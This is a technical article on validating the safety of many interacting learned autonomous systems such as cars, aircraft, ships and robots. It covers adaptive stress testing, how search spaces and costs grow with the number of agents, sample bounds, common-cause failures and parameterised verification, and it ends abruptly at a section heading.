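# Scaling safety validation to many interacting learned autonomous systems

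## Validating one learned system, and what changes when there are many

Safety validation means checking whether an autonomous system behaves safely in the environment where it will operate. Engineers apply it to self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance software, ships and robots. They rely heavily on simulation because testing an unfinished system in the real world can be dangerous. Many of these systems now act on learned policies. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes, and a learned policy is produced by training rather than written line by line by a programmer.

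The system under test is the policy whose safety is in question. It shares its environment with other agents. An agent is a single acting system with its own policy, such as an aircraft, a car or a pedestrian, and a background agent is any agent in the test other than the system under test. A disturbance is anything the tester can vary during the test, such as wind, an error in a sensor reading or the braking of the car ahead. A run is one simulated episode from a starting state to its end. A failure is an outcome that the safety specification forbids. For example, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives a specification that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment.

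A rule like that concerns both aircraft, so nobody can check it by inspecting only one aircraft's software. It also covers a stretch of time, so the tester must search over sequences with one disturbance per time step. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run.

### Three validation tasks

Write $x$ for a sequence of disturbances, $f(x)$ for the run that results, and $p(x)$ for the probability of that sequence in real operation, which testers take from expert judgement or estimate from data. Corso and colleagues then distinguish three tasks. Falsification is the search for any $x$ whose run breaks the specification. Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the failing $x$ with the largest $p(x)$. Failure probability estimation asks for

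$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ \text{breaks the specification}\}\right],$$

the chance that a run under the expected operating conditions ends in failure.

In practice, doing one of these tasks does not accomplish the others. Falsification can be too easy, because an oncoming car can swerve into one's lane at the last moment and cause a collision that no driver could avoid, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. Ranking failures by probability moves such cases down the list if the probability model is reasonably accurate. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. But that bound applies to one sequence at a time. A system with a vast number of different failures, each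 very improbable, can still fail often, and only an estimate of $P_{\text{fail}}$ would reveal this.

Such estimates require many runs when a system seldom fails. If a run fails with probability $p$, then $N$ independent runs all pass with probability $(1-p)^N$, so a tester needs about three million clean runs to exclude a failure probability of one in a million at 95% confidence. Aviation simulations reach this scale. Lee and colleagues reproduce US Federal Aviation Administration figures comparing two generations of collision-avoidance software over the same set of more than 75 million simulated encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 4.4 in 10,000 with the older system and 3.6 in 10,000 with its successor.

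When a test campaign finds no failure, its value depends on coverage, the share of relevant situations that the tests have exercised, which can be measured in several ways. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball, in the space of disturbance sequences, that contains no test. Star discrepancy is the largest difference, across regions of the space, between the fraction of tests that fall in a region and the fraction of the total volume that the region takes up. A tester can also measure coverage over the states of the environment, but Corso and colleagues note that many states may be unreachable whatever the disturbances, in which case full coverage is impossible.

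Testing only the hardest cases is generally unsound for self-driving cars, according to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), because a car that passes a critical test may still fail less critical ones. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) raises a similar doubt for policies that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. It recommends spreading tests evenly across the test space when nobody knows beforehand where the failures lie.

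### Why testers treat a learned policy as a black box

Formal verification represents the system as a mathematical model and tries to prove that no disturbance in the model leads to a failure. Such a proof would make the question of coverage unnecessary, but this approach seldom works for full-size learned policies. Analysts can verify properties of small neural networks from their weights, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of weights to be generally too large for such techniques. Lack of access to a system's internals can also prevent verification. Lee and colleagues, for example, received the aircraft software they tested as a compiled program that hid its internal state.

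Testers usually treat a learned policy as a black box, supplying inputs and observing outputs without assuming anything about how it works inside. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* presents this as giving up formal guarantees in exchange for scale. If a black-box search finds no failures, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor. The same source describes how confident testers can be in that case as an open problem.

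### Adaptive stress testing

Random sampling wastes nearly all its runs when failures are rare. Adaptive stress testing directs the sampling by treating the search for the most likely failure as a sequential decision problem, in which a program called the solver chooses disturbances to try to make the system under test fail. The method dates from 2015, when Lee and co-workers applied it to aircraft collision avoidance. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) extended it to cars, and its formulation had settled by 2020.

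The simplest driving test has one car and one pedestrian. The car approaches a crosswalk at about 25 miles per hour while the pedestrian walks towards its lane. The car follows a hand-written policy, the Intelligent Driver Model, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues modified it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. The solver doesn't use the policy's internals, so a neural network could replace the policy. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer describe a case where a network balances a pole on a cart while the solver pushes the cart.

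The solver controls the simulator with three commands: reset to the starting state, advance by one time step, and report whether the run is over. At each step the solver supplies a disturbance of six numbers. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and the other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The simulator then moves the pedestrian, passes the corrupted measurements to the car and lets the car respond. It returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a collision has occurred. The run ends at a collision or at a time limit.

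From these outputs the solver receives a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at a collision} \\ -10000 - 1000\,d & \text{at the time limit, without a collision} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the final distance between car and pedestrian. $M$, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a disturbance lies from average behaviour relative to the usual spread. On average, the pedestrian holds course and the sensors make no error, so a sudden lurch lowers the total but average behaviour does not. The large penalty steers the solver towards collisions, and the term in $d$ distinguishes a near miss from a run in which nothing happened. Among runs that end in a collision, the one with the least unusual disturbances gets the highest total.

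In the general formulation of Lee and colleagues, the reward at an ordinary step is $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, the log probability of the disturbance $x_t$ given the current state $s_t$. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total is also the most probable one. The crosswalk reward uses $-\log(1+M)$ as a proxy, so its best-scoring collision need not be the most likely one. Under the bell-shaped distribution that Koren and colleagues assume, log probability falls with the square of $M$. A single swerve with $M = 4$ is therefore much less probable than four small deviations with $M = 1$, but the proxy scores the swerve higher.

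Koren and colleagues compared two solvers, Monte Carlo tree search and deep reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of disturbance histories from the starting state. At each branching point it either tries a new disturbance or follows an existing branch, favouring branches with a high average reward and adding a bonus for rarely visited ones. From the edge of the tree it chooses disturbances at random until the run ends, then uses the result to update every branch it followed. It doesn't need access to the simulator's state because it only picks seeds for the random-number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so it can return to any earlier point by replay. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network that takes the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance.

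Tree search and deep reinforcement learning both found collisions, and deep reinforcement learning found higher-scoring ones in all three scenarios that Koren and colleagues tried. They also state that it needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. Their figures support this in two scenarios, but it needed 43% as many steps in the third, where a lone pedestrian starts 4 metres from the centre of the lane. To get the tree-search counts, they multiplied the average for a single search by 100, as an allowance for having confidence in the result. Without that factor, deep reinforcement learning's advantage shrinks to about sixfold for a pedestrian who starts 2 metres away, and tree search needs fewer steps at 4 metres.

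Some of the collisions were also more useful to a designer than others. From 2 metres, the solver steered the pedestrian into the car, which doesn't show how to improve the car. From 4 metres, the pedestrian more or less held course and the car hit them anyway because the driver model ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road, a flaw that a designer can fix. To find only fixable flaws, a tester would have to include responsibility in the definition of failure, which Koren and colleagues left to future work. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer name two further limits. The method needs accurate models of all the actors, and the solver can settle on a failure that is only locally optimal.

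Adaptive stress testing is still in use. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), the Julia programming language conference, demonstrated stress tests of aircraft collision avoidance with algorithms from *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026). In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test one ship's collision-avoidance system against several ships that a single solver steers. Their simulator joins sealed component models and exposes only part of its state, so they gave the solver a network with a memory of earlier observations. They added more ships partly because a previous version with one hostile ship had found near-collisions but no collisions. They report that the trained solver carries over to different encounters, and that they could make it effective against another version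 of the collision-avoidance system.

### From one system to many

That test still has only one ship under test, and the other ships are background agents. Adding background agents makes the search larger. At the crosswalk, a second pedestrian doubles the joint disturbance (the disturbances of all agents at one time step) from six numbers to twelve, so the solver must choose 1,200 numbers over a 100-step run instead of 600. Tree search also had trouble coordinating the two pedestrians because one random seed drove both, so the solver could not adjust one path without redrawing the other.

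Tree search needed about 3.3 times as many simulator steps with two pedestrians as with one who started 2 metres away. But moving the lone pedestrian's starting point from 2 metres to 4 cut the number of steps by a factor of about 265, so in this small experiment the starting position mattered far more than the number of pedestrians. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer warn against leaving out background agents to save computation, since a simplified scene may lack the complexity that produces rare but important failures.

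A different problem arises when several copies of the system under test meet. If two aircraft approach each other at the same height and their copies of the same collision-avoidance software both advise a climb, the advice does not separate them. ACAS X, the system that Lee and colleagues tested, therefore broadcasts a message with each advisory so that nearby copies do not choose the same vertical direction. Testing one copy among aircraft without the software would not test these messages.

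Copies also change what the tester can vary. A background agent's behaviour comes from a probability model, and the solver can alter it at a penalty, but a second copy's behaviour comes from the policy under test. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, every aircraft carried identical software, and the solver could vary only what the pilots did of their own accord. Updating the policy then changes both sides of the encounter at once, so earlier results about how the other aircraft behaves are no longer reliable. A defect in the policy is also present on both sides, which can lead to common-cause failure, where several agents fail together because they share a model, an input or a service. Fleet size alone does not create this situation, since a thousand identical cars that only ever meet human drivers each pose the one-system problem.

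Finally, agents may fail as a group even when no single agent has failed. Lee and colleagues found an example with three aircraft, whose copies of ACAS X coordinate in pairs. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two stays level while they climb or descend around it. In rare encounters, all three receive conflicting messages and ACAS X gives them all the same climb rate to follow, so they get closer without gaining vertical separation. Each copy follows a rule that works when only one aircraft receives conflicting messages. A test with two aircraft cannot reproduce the failure, nor can a test that checks each aircraft's response separately. The specification therefore has to refer to the joint state, which is the states of all the agents at one time step.

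## How the search space and the cost grow with the number of agents

Adding agents to a test increases both the number of situations to search and the time each run takes. The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of agents, while run time usually grows somewhere between linearly and quadratically. Neither growth rate is enough to determine how many runs a tester needs, and the number needed to estimate a failure probability doesn't depend on the number of situations.

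### Joint states and joint disturbances

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, simulate a car that turns left at a T-junction while one or four other cars approach. They round each car's position and speed to one of 15 values each. Each car also has a turn signal that is on or off and a choice of two lanes, so it has 15 × 15 × 2 × 2 = 900 possible states. With two cars in total, there are $900^2$ = 810,000 joint states, few enough for a computer to enumerate. With five, there are $900^5$, or about $5.9 \times 10^{14}$, which is too many to enumerate in practice.

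Disturbances multiply in the same way, and then again over time. At every step of 0.18 seconds, each background car either drives normally or does one of six other things: it slows down or speeds up, moderately or sharply, or it switches its turn signal, or it changes its mind about turning. That makes $d = 7$ disturbances per agent. With $n$ background agents and $T$ time steps there are

$$d^{\,n} \ \text{joint disturbances per step} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d^{\,nT} \ \text{sequences.}$$

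Four background cars give $7^4 = 2{,}401$ joint disturbances per step. Over 20 steps, which is less than four seconds of driving, they give about $4 \times 10^{67}$ sequences, compared with about $8 \times 10^{16}$ for a single background car. The exponent is the product $nT$, so doubling the number of agents $n$ enlarges the search as much as doubling the number of steps $T$.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer made the search manageable by letting only one car deviate at each step, which leaves 4 × 7 = 28 choices for four cars. In their disturbance model, each car drives normally with probability 0.976 at each step, so two or more of the four deviate together at only 0.3% of steps, and the restriction excludes little. With 100 cars, two or more would deviate together at about 70% of steps, so the same restriction would exclude most of what happens.

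### Which agents fail, in what order, running which version

A tester may also have to choose which agents are faulty. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ faulty agents out of $n$, so picking 5 out of 100 gives about 75 million possible subsets. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) considers 100 faulty agents out of 1,000, which gives about $6 \times 10^{139}$. For each subset, the tester must also search for what those agents could do to cause the most harm.

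Order matters when agents act in turn, as when language-model agents write in a shared conversation and each reads what the earlier ones wrote. Ten agents can speak in $10!$ orders, about 3.6 million, and twenty in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. If the order can change every round, the number of possible sequences over $k$ rounds is the number of orders for one round raised to the power $k$.

Fleets also tend to run a mixture of software versions during an update. With three versions and 100 vehicles, there are $3^{100}$ possible assignments, about $5 \times 10^{47}$. If the vehicles are otherwise interchangeable, only the number running each version matters, and there are 5,151 mixtures. The larger figure counts a new case whenever two vehicles swap versions. Many of the very large counts in multi-agent testing include this kind of repetition, which testers can remove whenever the agents really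 are interchangeable.

Developers of learned systems avoid much of this growth during training by giving each agent its own policy, so they don't have to learn over joint actions, whose number grows exponentially. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) make this point in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but add that testing cannot avoid the growth this way and conclude that every executed test counts. That conclusion is right for a search that must find a particular rare combination, but it's less clear for other kinds of test, because the number of runs needed does not always depend on the number of combinations.

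### What one run costs

At every step, a simulator evaluates each agent's policy and works out which agents touch or sense one another. If $c_{\text{policy}}$ and $c_{\text{pair}}$ are the costs of one policy evaluation and one pairwise check, a run of $T$ steps costs roughly

$$C_{\text{run}} \approx T\,\bigl(n\,c_{\text{policy}} + m\,c_{\text{pair}}\bigr), \qquad m \le \frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs that the simulator actually checks. Going from 100 to 1,000 agents multiplies the policy evaluations by 10 and the possible pairs by 101.

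*IR-SIM* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed five robot simulators over this range. Every robot carried a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, and each simulator ran on one processor core.

| Simulator | Time per step, 100 robots | Time per step, 1,000 robots | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRoboSim | 818 ms | 100,510 ms | 123× |
| JaxNav | 50 ms | 4,769 ms | 95× |
| VMAS | 147 ms | 12,602 ms | 86× |
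| MVSim | 16.6 ms | 280 ms | 17× |
| IR-SIM | 16.6 ms | 178 ms | 11× |

Three of the simulators slow down roughly in proportion to the number of pairs of robots. IR-SIM, built by Han and colleagues, slows down almost linearly with the number of robots. It processes all the laser beams in one batch and uses a spatial index to find robots close enough to touch before running the exact collision test. The index works well here partly because the arena grew with the number of robots, so each robot kept about the same number of neighbours. In an airspace of fixed size, adding drones would leave a larger share of pairs close enough to need checking. Some of IR-SIM's work still grows faster than the number of robots. Without LiDAR, its step time rises 43-fold over the same range, from 1.4 to 59 milliseconds.

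For small groups, computing time grows roughly linearly with the number of agents, even without special care. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, measured 35,500 simulation steps per second on an ordinary processor with two drones in each simulated world, and 3,200 with twenty. That is about 71,000 and 64,000 drone-steps per second, so the computing time per drone hardly changed. OmniDrones, a simulator that runs on graphics processors (GPUs), was slower with two drones but lost only 3% of its speed when the number rose to twenty, probably because the hardware had spare capacity.

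The level of physical detail in a simulation often affects computing time more than the number of agents does. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 19,250 agent-steps per second for 256 road scenes with 16 cars each when the simulator models suspension, contact and road friction. It reports over a million steps per second for GPUDrive, which moves cars by a simplified formula. In the paper's tests, driving policies trained with full physics succeeded 99.5% of the time under simplified motion, but policies trained under simplified motion succeeded only 47.3% of the time with full physics. A tester who used only the fast simulator would miss many of those failures.

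Headline simulator speeds also tend to leave out work that a safety test needs. The ship simulator in *JaxNaviSim* (2026) reaches 9.2 million steps per second on one GPU when it controls a single ship in each world, and 124 million when it controls all of them. A workload with full observations and checks for hull collisions runs at 1.28 million. Evaluating the policies also takes time. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports over a million steps per second for a driving simulator with 32 agents per scene, but about 46,000 once the neural network and its training updates are included. A safety test doesn't need the training updates, but it still has to run the network. In one of the comparisons by Han and colleagues, a robot moves among five simulated pedestrians, and its network takes 27 milliseconds while the simulator takes 2.5. Only the robot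 uses the network in that comparison. A test with $n$ copies needs $n$ evaluations, although running many of them in one batch greatly reduces the time each one takes.

In expensive simulations, each agent may need its own hardware. *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* (2026) describes a simulator in which a neural network generates what each agent sees. The simulator uses one GPU per agent, for up to 80 agents.

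For language-model agents, the usual unit of cost is the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Suppose that each of $n$ agents writes $m$ tokens per round for $R$ rounds and rereads the whole conversation each time. Together they write $nmR$ tokens, but they read

$$n^2 m\,\frac{R(R-1)}{2}.$$

Ten agents that write 200 tokens in each of 20 rounds read 3.8 million tokens in one run, and a hundred agents read 380 million. If the service stores the text it has already processed, these totals fall to a tenth, but they still grow with the square of the number of agents. Growth becomes linear only if each agent reads messages from a limited number of others.

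All of this growth is much slower than that of $d^{\,nT}$. Increasing the number of agents from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the number of possible pairs by about 11,000, while the number of joint disturbances per step grows from under 300 million to a number with 846 digits.

### How many runs a probability estimate needs

The formula for clean runs given earlier, $(1-p)^N$, contains no $n$. It applies to runs of the whole system in which the tester draws the starting state and all disturbances from the expected operating conditions. Setting it to 5% gives

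$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. About 3,000 clean runs exclude a failure probability of 0.001 or more at 95% confidence, whether the system has two agents or two thousand. Each run contributes a single result, pass or fail, and the calculation uses only those results. How many other runs the tester might have drawn makes no difference.

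The number of agents still affects how long the runs take. In IR-SIM, 3,000 runs of 500 steps would take about 23 minutes on one core with 10 robots and about 74 hours with 1,000 robots, plus the time to run the policies. A detailed simulation of a much smaller scene can take a similar amount of time. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports about 55 runs per hour on eight GPUs for a robot benchmark, after heavy optimisation. At that speed, 3,000 runs would take about 54 hours.

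A stricter target does increase the number of runs needed. With those 1,000 robots, the three million clean runs needed for a target of one in a million would take more than eight years on one core. Importance sampling is meant to reduce this computation by drawing dangerous runs more often and then correcting for the oversampling.

The same reasoning applies to distance driven. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, and up to one per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. To show at 95% confidence that a fleet crashes no more often than the national figure, a company needs about 2.4 million kilometres without a crash, compared with about 74,000 for the San Francisco figure. If crashes are independent, it makes no difference whether one car drives that distance or a thousand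 cars share it.

### Testing pairs instead of the whole system

Bounding a failure probability by plain sampling takes more testing when agents are tested in pairs than when they are all tested together, even though the search space for pairs is much smaller.

Thirty agents form 435 pairs. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that agents $i$ and $j$ cause a failure between them. If every failure of the system is a failure of at least one pair, the union bound gives

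$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \sum_{i<j} p_{ij}.$$

This holds whether or not the pair failures are independent. To show that the right-hand side is below 0.001, the tester can run each pair $M$ times. The chance that no trial fails is at most $e^{-M \sum p_{ij}}$, so $M$ must be about 3,000, as for whole-system runs. For 435 pairs, that makes about 1.3 million trials. If all pairs are alike, the tester can run only one of them, but the total is the same because that pair's failure probability must be below $0.001/435$, or about 2.3 in a million. Showing that each of 435 different pairs meets this limit, with 95% confidence for each, would take about 570 million trials.

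One run of the whole system contains all 435 pairs at once. It takes more computation than a single pair trial, but whole-system testing still takes less in total. Counting an agent once for every run it takes part in, the 3,000 whole-system runs simulate 90,000 agents, while the 1.3 million pair trials simulate 2.6 million. With $n$ agents, the pair trials need $n-1$ times as many policy evaluations.

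The pair method also depends on stronger assumptions. Each pair must meet under the same conditions as it would in the crowd, even though the other 28 agents are not there to push the two together. Every failure must also come from an interaction between just two agents, and the three aircraft with conflicting advisories are a counterexample. Pair tests are still useful for finding failures, because a search over 810,000 joint states can succeed where a search over $5.9 \times 10^{14}$ cannot. They also help explain failures once they are found.

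### What the rule of three assumes

The rule applies only if the runs are independent. A tester who starts 100 runs from each of 30 recorded traffic scenes has 3,000 runs, but if the scene largely determines the outcome, they provide an amount of evidence closer to that from 30 independent runs than from 3,000.

It also needs the right operating distribution. If no situation is more than $c$ times as likely in real operation as in the test, then the real failure probability is at most $c$ times the tested one. However, $c$ can grow quickly with the number of agents. Suppose every agent does a certain kind of hard braking 10% more often in real operation than in the model. A failure that needs two agents to brake like this is then about 1.2 times as likely as in the test, but one that needs all 30 is about 17 times as likely, because $1.1^{30} \approx 17$. Modelling error therefore makes the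 calculation depend on the number of agents again, although only for failures that involve many agents at once. The test gives no bound for situations that the model leaves out completely.

Finally, the bound holds only while the system stays the same. A bound for 30 agents does not apply to 60, because the larger group is a different system and needs its own 3,000 runs. A software update also creates a different system that needs new runs. Language-model agents that carry memories from one run to the next may change during the campaign even without an update, in which case later runs test a different system from earlier ones.

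### When agents fail together

If $n$ agents fail independently, each with probability $p$, at least one of them fails with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each of $N$ agents fails independently with probability $p$, the probability that at least one fails is $1-(1-p)^N$. For 100 agents and $p = 0.001$, this is 9.5%. A tester could measure $p$ for one agent and use this formula to calculate the risk for the fleet, but the result would be inaccurate if a common cause can make several agents fail together.

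Suppose the only cause of failure is a corrupted map update, which happens in one run out of a thousand and reaches every vehicle. Each vehicle still fails with probability 0.001, and the average number of failures per run is still 0.1. But the chance that any vehicle fails is now 0.1% instead of 9.5%, and when one fails, all 100 do. The formula overstates the chance of any failure by a factor of 95. Assuming independence also gives a probability of $10^{-300}$ for losing the whole fleet, when the true value is $10^{-3}$.

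When one agent is supposed to make up for another's mistake, even a small shared cause of failure can make joint failure much more likely. Suppose two aircraft collide only if both fail to avoid each other, and each fails with probability 0.001. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability one in a million. If instead a tenth of each aircraft's risk comes from a cause that affects both, the probability that both fail is $0.0001 + 0.0009^2$, or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Testing one aircraft alone could not reveal the difference, because its failure probability is 0.001 in both cases.

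Learned systems often have this structure by design. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that GPUDrive and GIGAFLOW, another driving simulator, train a single policy to control every vehicle in a scene, which saves time and memory. Gross and colleagues describe training cooperating agents with either one shared network or a separate network for each agent. Separate networks let each agent specialise in its role, but the number of networks to train grows with the number of agents. When agents share a network, an input that causes one copy to fail will also cause any other copy that receives it to fail. The copies do not necessarily fail at the same time, because those in different positions receive different inputs.

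Whole-system runs measure the rate of common-cause failures correctly if the shared cause varies from run to run. If the tester completes all 3,000 runs in one afternoon while a single map server works normally, the tester has only one observation of the server. Records from live fleets have the same problem. A hundred cars that drive for 30 days without a failure give 3,000 car-days, which would bound the daily failure probability at 0.001 if the car-days were independent. For a cause that hits every car on the same day, there are only 30 observations, and the bound is about 0.095.

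### What worst-case complexity means for a tester

Planning for several agents is provably much harder than planning for one. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) study how hard it is to decide whether any policy earns at least a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps. In a Markov decision process, one agent sees the full state. In a partially observable one, the agent sees only part of it. In a decentralised one, several agents share a reward, and each must act on its own observations.

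| Decision problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent, full view of the state | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One agent, partial view | PSPACE-complete: probably not solvable in polynomial time |
| Two or more agents, each with its own partial view | NEXP-complete: certainly not solvable in polynomial time, and probably doubly exponential |

The number of possible policies helps explain the last row. A policy for an agent with partial information must specify an action for every history of observations. With two possible observations per step, there are 2,046 histories over ten steps, so an agent with only two actions has $2^{2046}$ possible policies. This count is the same for a single agent, so it doesn't by itself explain why the problem is harder with two. To prove the hardness, Bernstein and colleagues build a problem in which each of two agents sees a different position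 on an enormous grid and must name a tile for it. The tiles have to fit together, but neither agent knows which position the other has seen. The agents can succeed every time only if they have agreed beforehand on a consistent tiling of the whole grid, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete.

Planning moves into a harder complexity class when a second agent is added, and it stays in that class with ten. The difficulty therefore comes more from the agents' private information than from the size of the group.

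The result by Bernstein and colleagues concerns finding a good joint policy, so it matters less to a tester, who receives policies that are already fixed. Their proof uses the fact that, once the joint policy is fixed, the whole team can be treated as one agent whose observation combines everyone's observations. Computing the team's exact expected reward may still take exponential time, but a tester can estimate the failure probability from sampled runs.

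The search for failures is also usually a one-agent problem, because a single solver sees the full simulator state and chooses every disturbance. The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, which can be solved in time polynomial in the number of joint states. That number is $900^n$ in the driving example, so the time bound still grows exponentially with $n$, but solving the problem doesn't add another exponential.

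The harder complexity classes apply again when the tester searches for the worst that a group of agents could do while each acts on its own observations, as hijacked drones without radio contact would have to. Li and colleagues prove that choosing which agents to hijack is itself NP-hard. Judging failures can also be hard, because a developer may object that no set of policies could have prevented a given collision. Settling that would mean finding the best decentralised policies for the situation, which nobody can do efficiently in general. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, note that even approximating the best solution is in the same complexity class as finding it.

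They also identify easier classes of problem, using the example of two rovers on a grid. If neither rover's movements nor observations affect the other's, the transition probabilities separate into $P = P_1 \times P_2$. This independence can lower the complexity, in some cases to polynomial time. The separation fails if both rovers can push the same rock, or if one rover's lamp changes what the other sees. When agents are separable, a tester could simulate each one alone and compare the recorded paths afterwards. This doesn't work for collision-avoidance systems, which are designed to make each agent's movement depend on the others.

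### Why a large space can be easy to search

Worst-case results describe the hardest problems of a given size, and a problem with a large test space need not be one of them. If a fraction $\rho$ of the sequences fail, uniform random search needs $1/\rho$ runs on average to find a failure. With four background cars there are $4 \times 10^{67}$ sequences, but if one in a thousand leads to a collision, random search needs only a thousand runs on average. One background car gives only $8 \times 10^{16}$ sequences, but if just one of them fails, it is practically impossible to find by chance.

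The number of agents that a failure requires matters just as much. Take 100 agents, 20 steps and six kinds of deviation from normal behaviour, and suppose that a failure needs $k$ agents to deviate once each while the others do nothing in particular. The tester then has

$$\binom{100}{k}\,(6 \times 20)^k$$

combinations to try. That is 12,000 for one agent, about 71 million for two and about 280 billion for three, whereas the full space has $7^{2000}$ sequences. Searching for failures that need one or two agents is feasible with fast simulators, even in a group of 100. Each further agent makes the search thousands of times longer.

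Larger groups can make failures easier to find, because if any two agents can collide, more agents mean more pairs and so more chances of a collision per run. Han and colleagues placed 5 or 10 robots in the same 10-by-10-metre arena and ran 100 episodes with each of eight controllers. Going from 5 to 10 robots raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. The share of episodes with a collision rose from 6% to 20% for the learned controller RL-RVO, and from 17% to 55% for a geometric method called VO-polytope. If each pair collided independently at the rate implied by the five-robot episodes, the ten-robot figures would be 24% and 57%, so the growth in pairs could account for most of the change. Another learned controller, CADRL, rose from 6% to 40%, well above the 24% that the growth in pairs would predict, perhaps because a crowded arena leaves less room to escape. Two controllers had no collisions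 at either size.

Failures can also become rarer as the number of agents grows. In the junction test by Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, ordinary sampling found 8 failures per thousand runs with two cars and 1.1 with five. Testers therefore can't infer the failure rate from the number of agents and have to measure it for each system.

If thirty agents each deviate independently with a probability of 0.001, they all deviate at once with a probability of $10^{-90}$. That joint event would be very hard to find by search, but it would also be too rare to matter in operation. But an outage of a service that all thirty agents use can produce the same event in one step. A search can reach it as easily as it reaches one car braking if the tester models the outage as a single disturbance. If the tester models only separate faults in separate agents, neither random sampling nor a guided search is likely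 to find it.

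## Proofs that cover any number of agents

A bound from 3,000 clean runs with 30 agents no longer applies once a thirty-first agent joins. Parameterised verification avoids this problem by proving that a property holds for every number of agents $n$. The proof covers every possible run, so it doesn't depend on an operating distribution either. However, the method requires a mathematical model of the agents, and the strongest results hold only for simple agents that interact in restricted ways. For agents controlled by neural networks, existing proofs cover small groups of fixed size. One theorem covers groups of any size, but a trained network may not meet its conditions.

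### Cutoffs

Parameterised verification usually starts from a template, which describes one agent as a finite set of states and the moves between them. The system $\mathcal{T}(n)$ consists of $n$ copies of the template. Nobody can check $\mathcal{T}(2)$, $\mathcal{T}(3)$ and so on for ever, so one common strategy is to find a cutoff, a number $c$ for which

$$\mathcal{T}(c) \models \varphi \iff \mathcal{T}(n) \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } n \ge c,$$

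where $\mathcal{T}(n) \models \varphi$ means that the system with $n$ agents has the property $\varphi$. One check with $c$ agents then settles the question for every larger group, and the tester can check any smaller groups one by one.

*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) gives an example with robots that each move along their own track from position 0. In every round, the environment pushes each robot one place forward unless it has halted, and the robot's sensor gives its position to within one place. A robot halts when its sensor reads 3 or more, and it should stop in the goal region, positions 2 to 4.

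One requirement is that a robot never leaves the goal region after entering it. This involves a single robot and has a cutoff of 1, so a check with one robot proves it for any number. Another requirement is that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region. (A robot "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every joint state consistent with the robot's own state.) This requirement relates two robots at a time and has a cutoff of 2, and the check with two robots succeeds. A third property, that a halted robot knows the others have halted too, does not hold. At position 2, one robot's sensor may read 3 while another's reads 2, so one robot halts and the other moves on. The two-robot check finds this counterexample, so the property also fails for every larger group.

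For the class of systems that Kouvaros and Lomuscio define, the cutoff always equals the number of agents that the property mentions. Their proof compares a large group with a group that contains only the mentioned agents, say robots 1 and 2. Any run of the large group is also a run of the small one if we ignore the other robots, whose moves then look like pauses. Conversely, we can turn any run of the small group into a run of the large one by adding robots that copy robot 1. A copy is in the same state as robot 1 whenever all robots have to act together, so it never blocks a move that robot 1 would allow. Robots 1 and 2 therefore behave the same in both groups, apart from pauses. The argument requires a language in which no property can depend on pauses, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio leave out the phrase "at the next step". Including it would make it possible to count the agents and would make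 the general problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could solve every case.

The cutoffs are this small because the agents hardly interact. In each step, either one agent acts alone or all agents take the same action. No agent can respond to the position of a particular neighbour, so collision avoidance doesn't fit this class.

### What identical agents save

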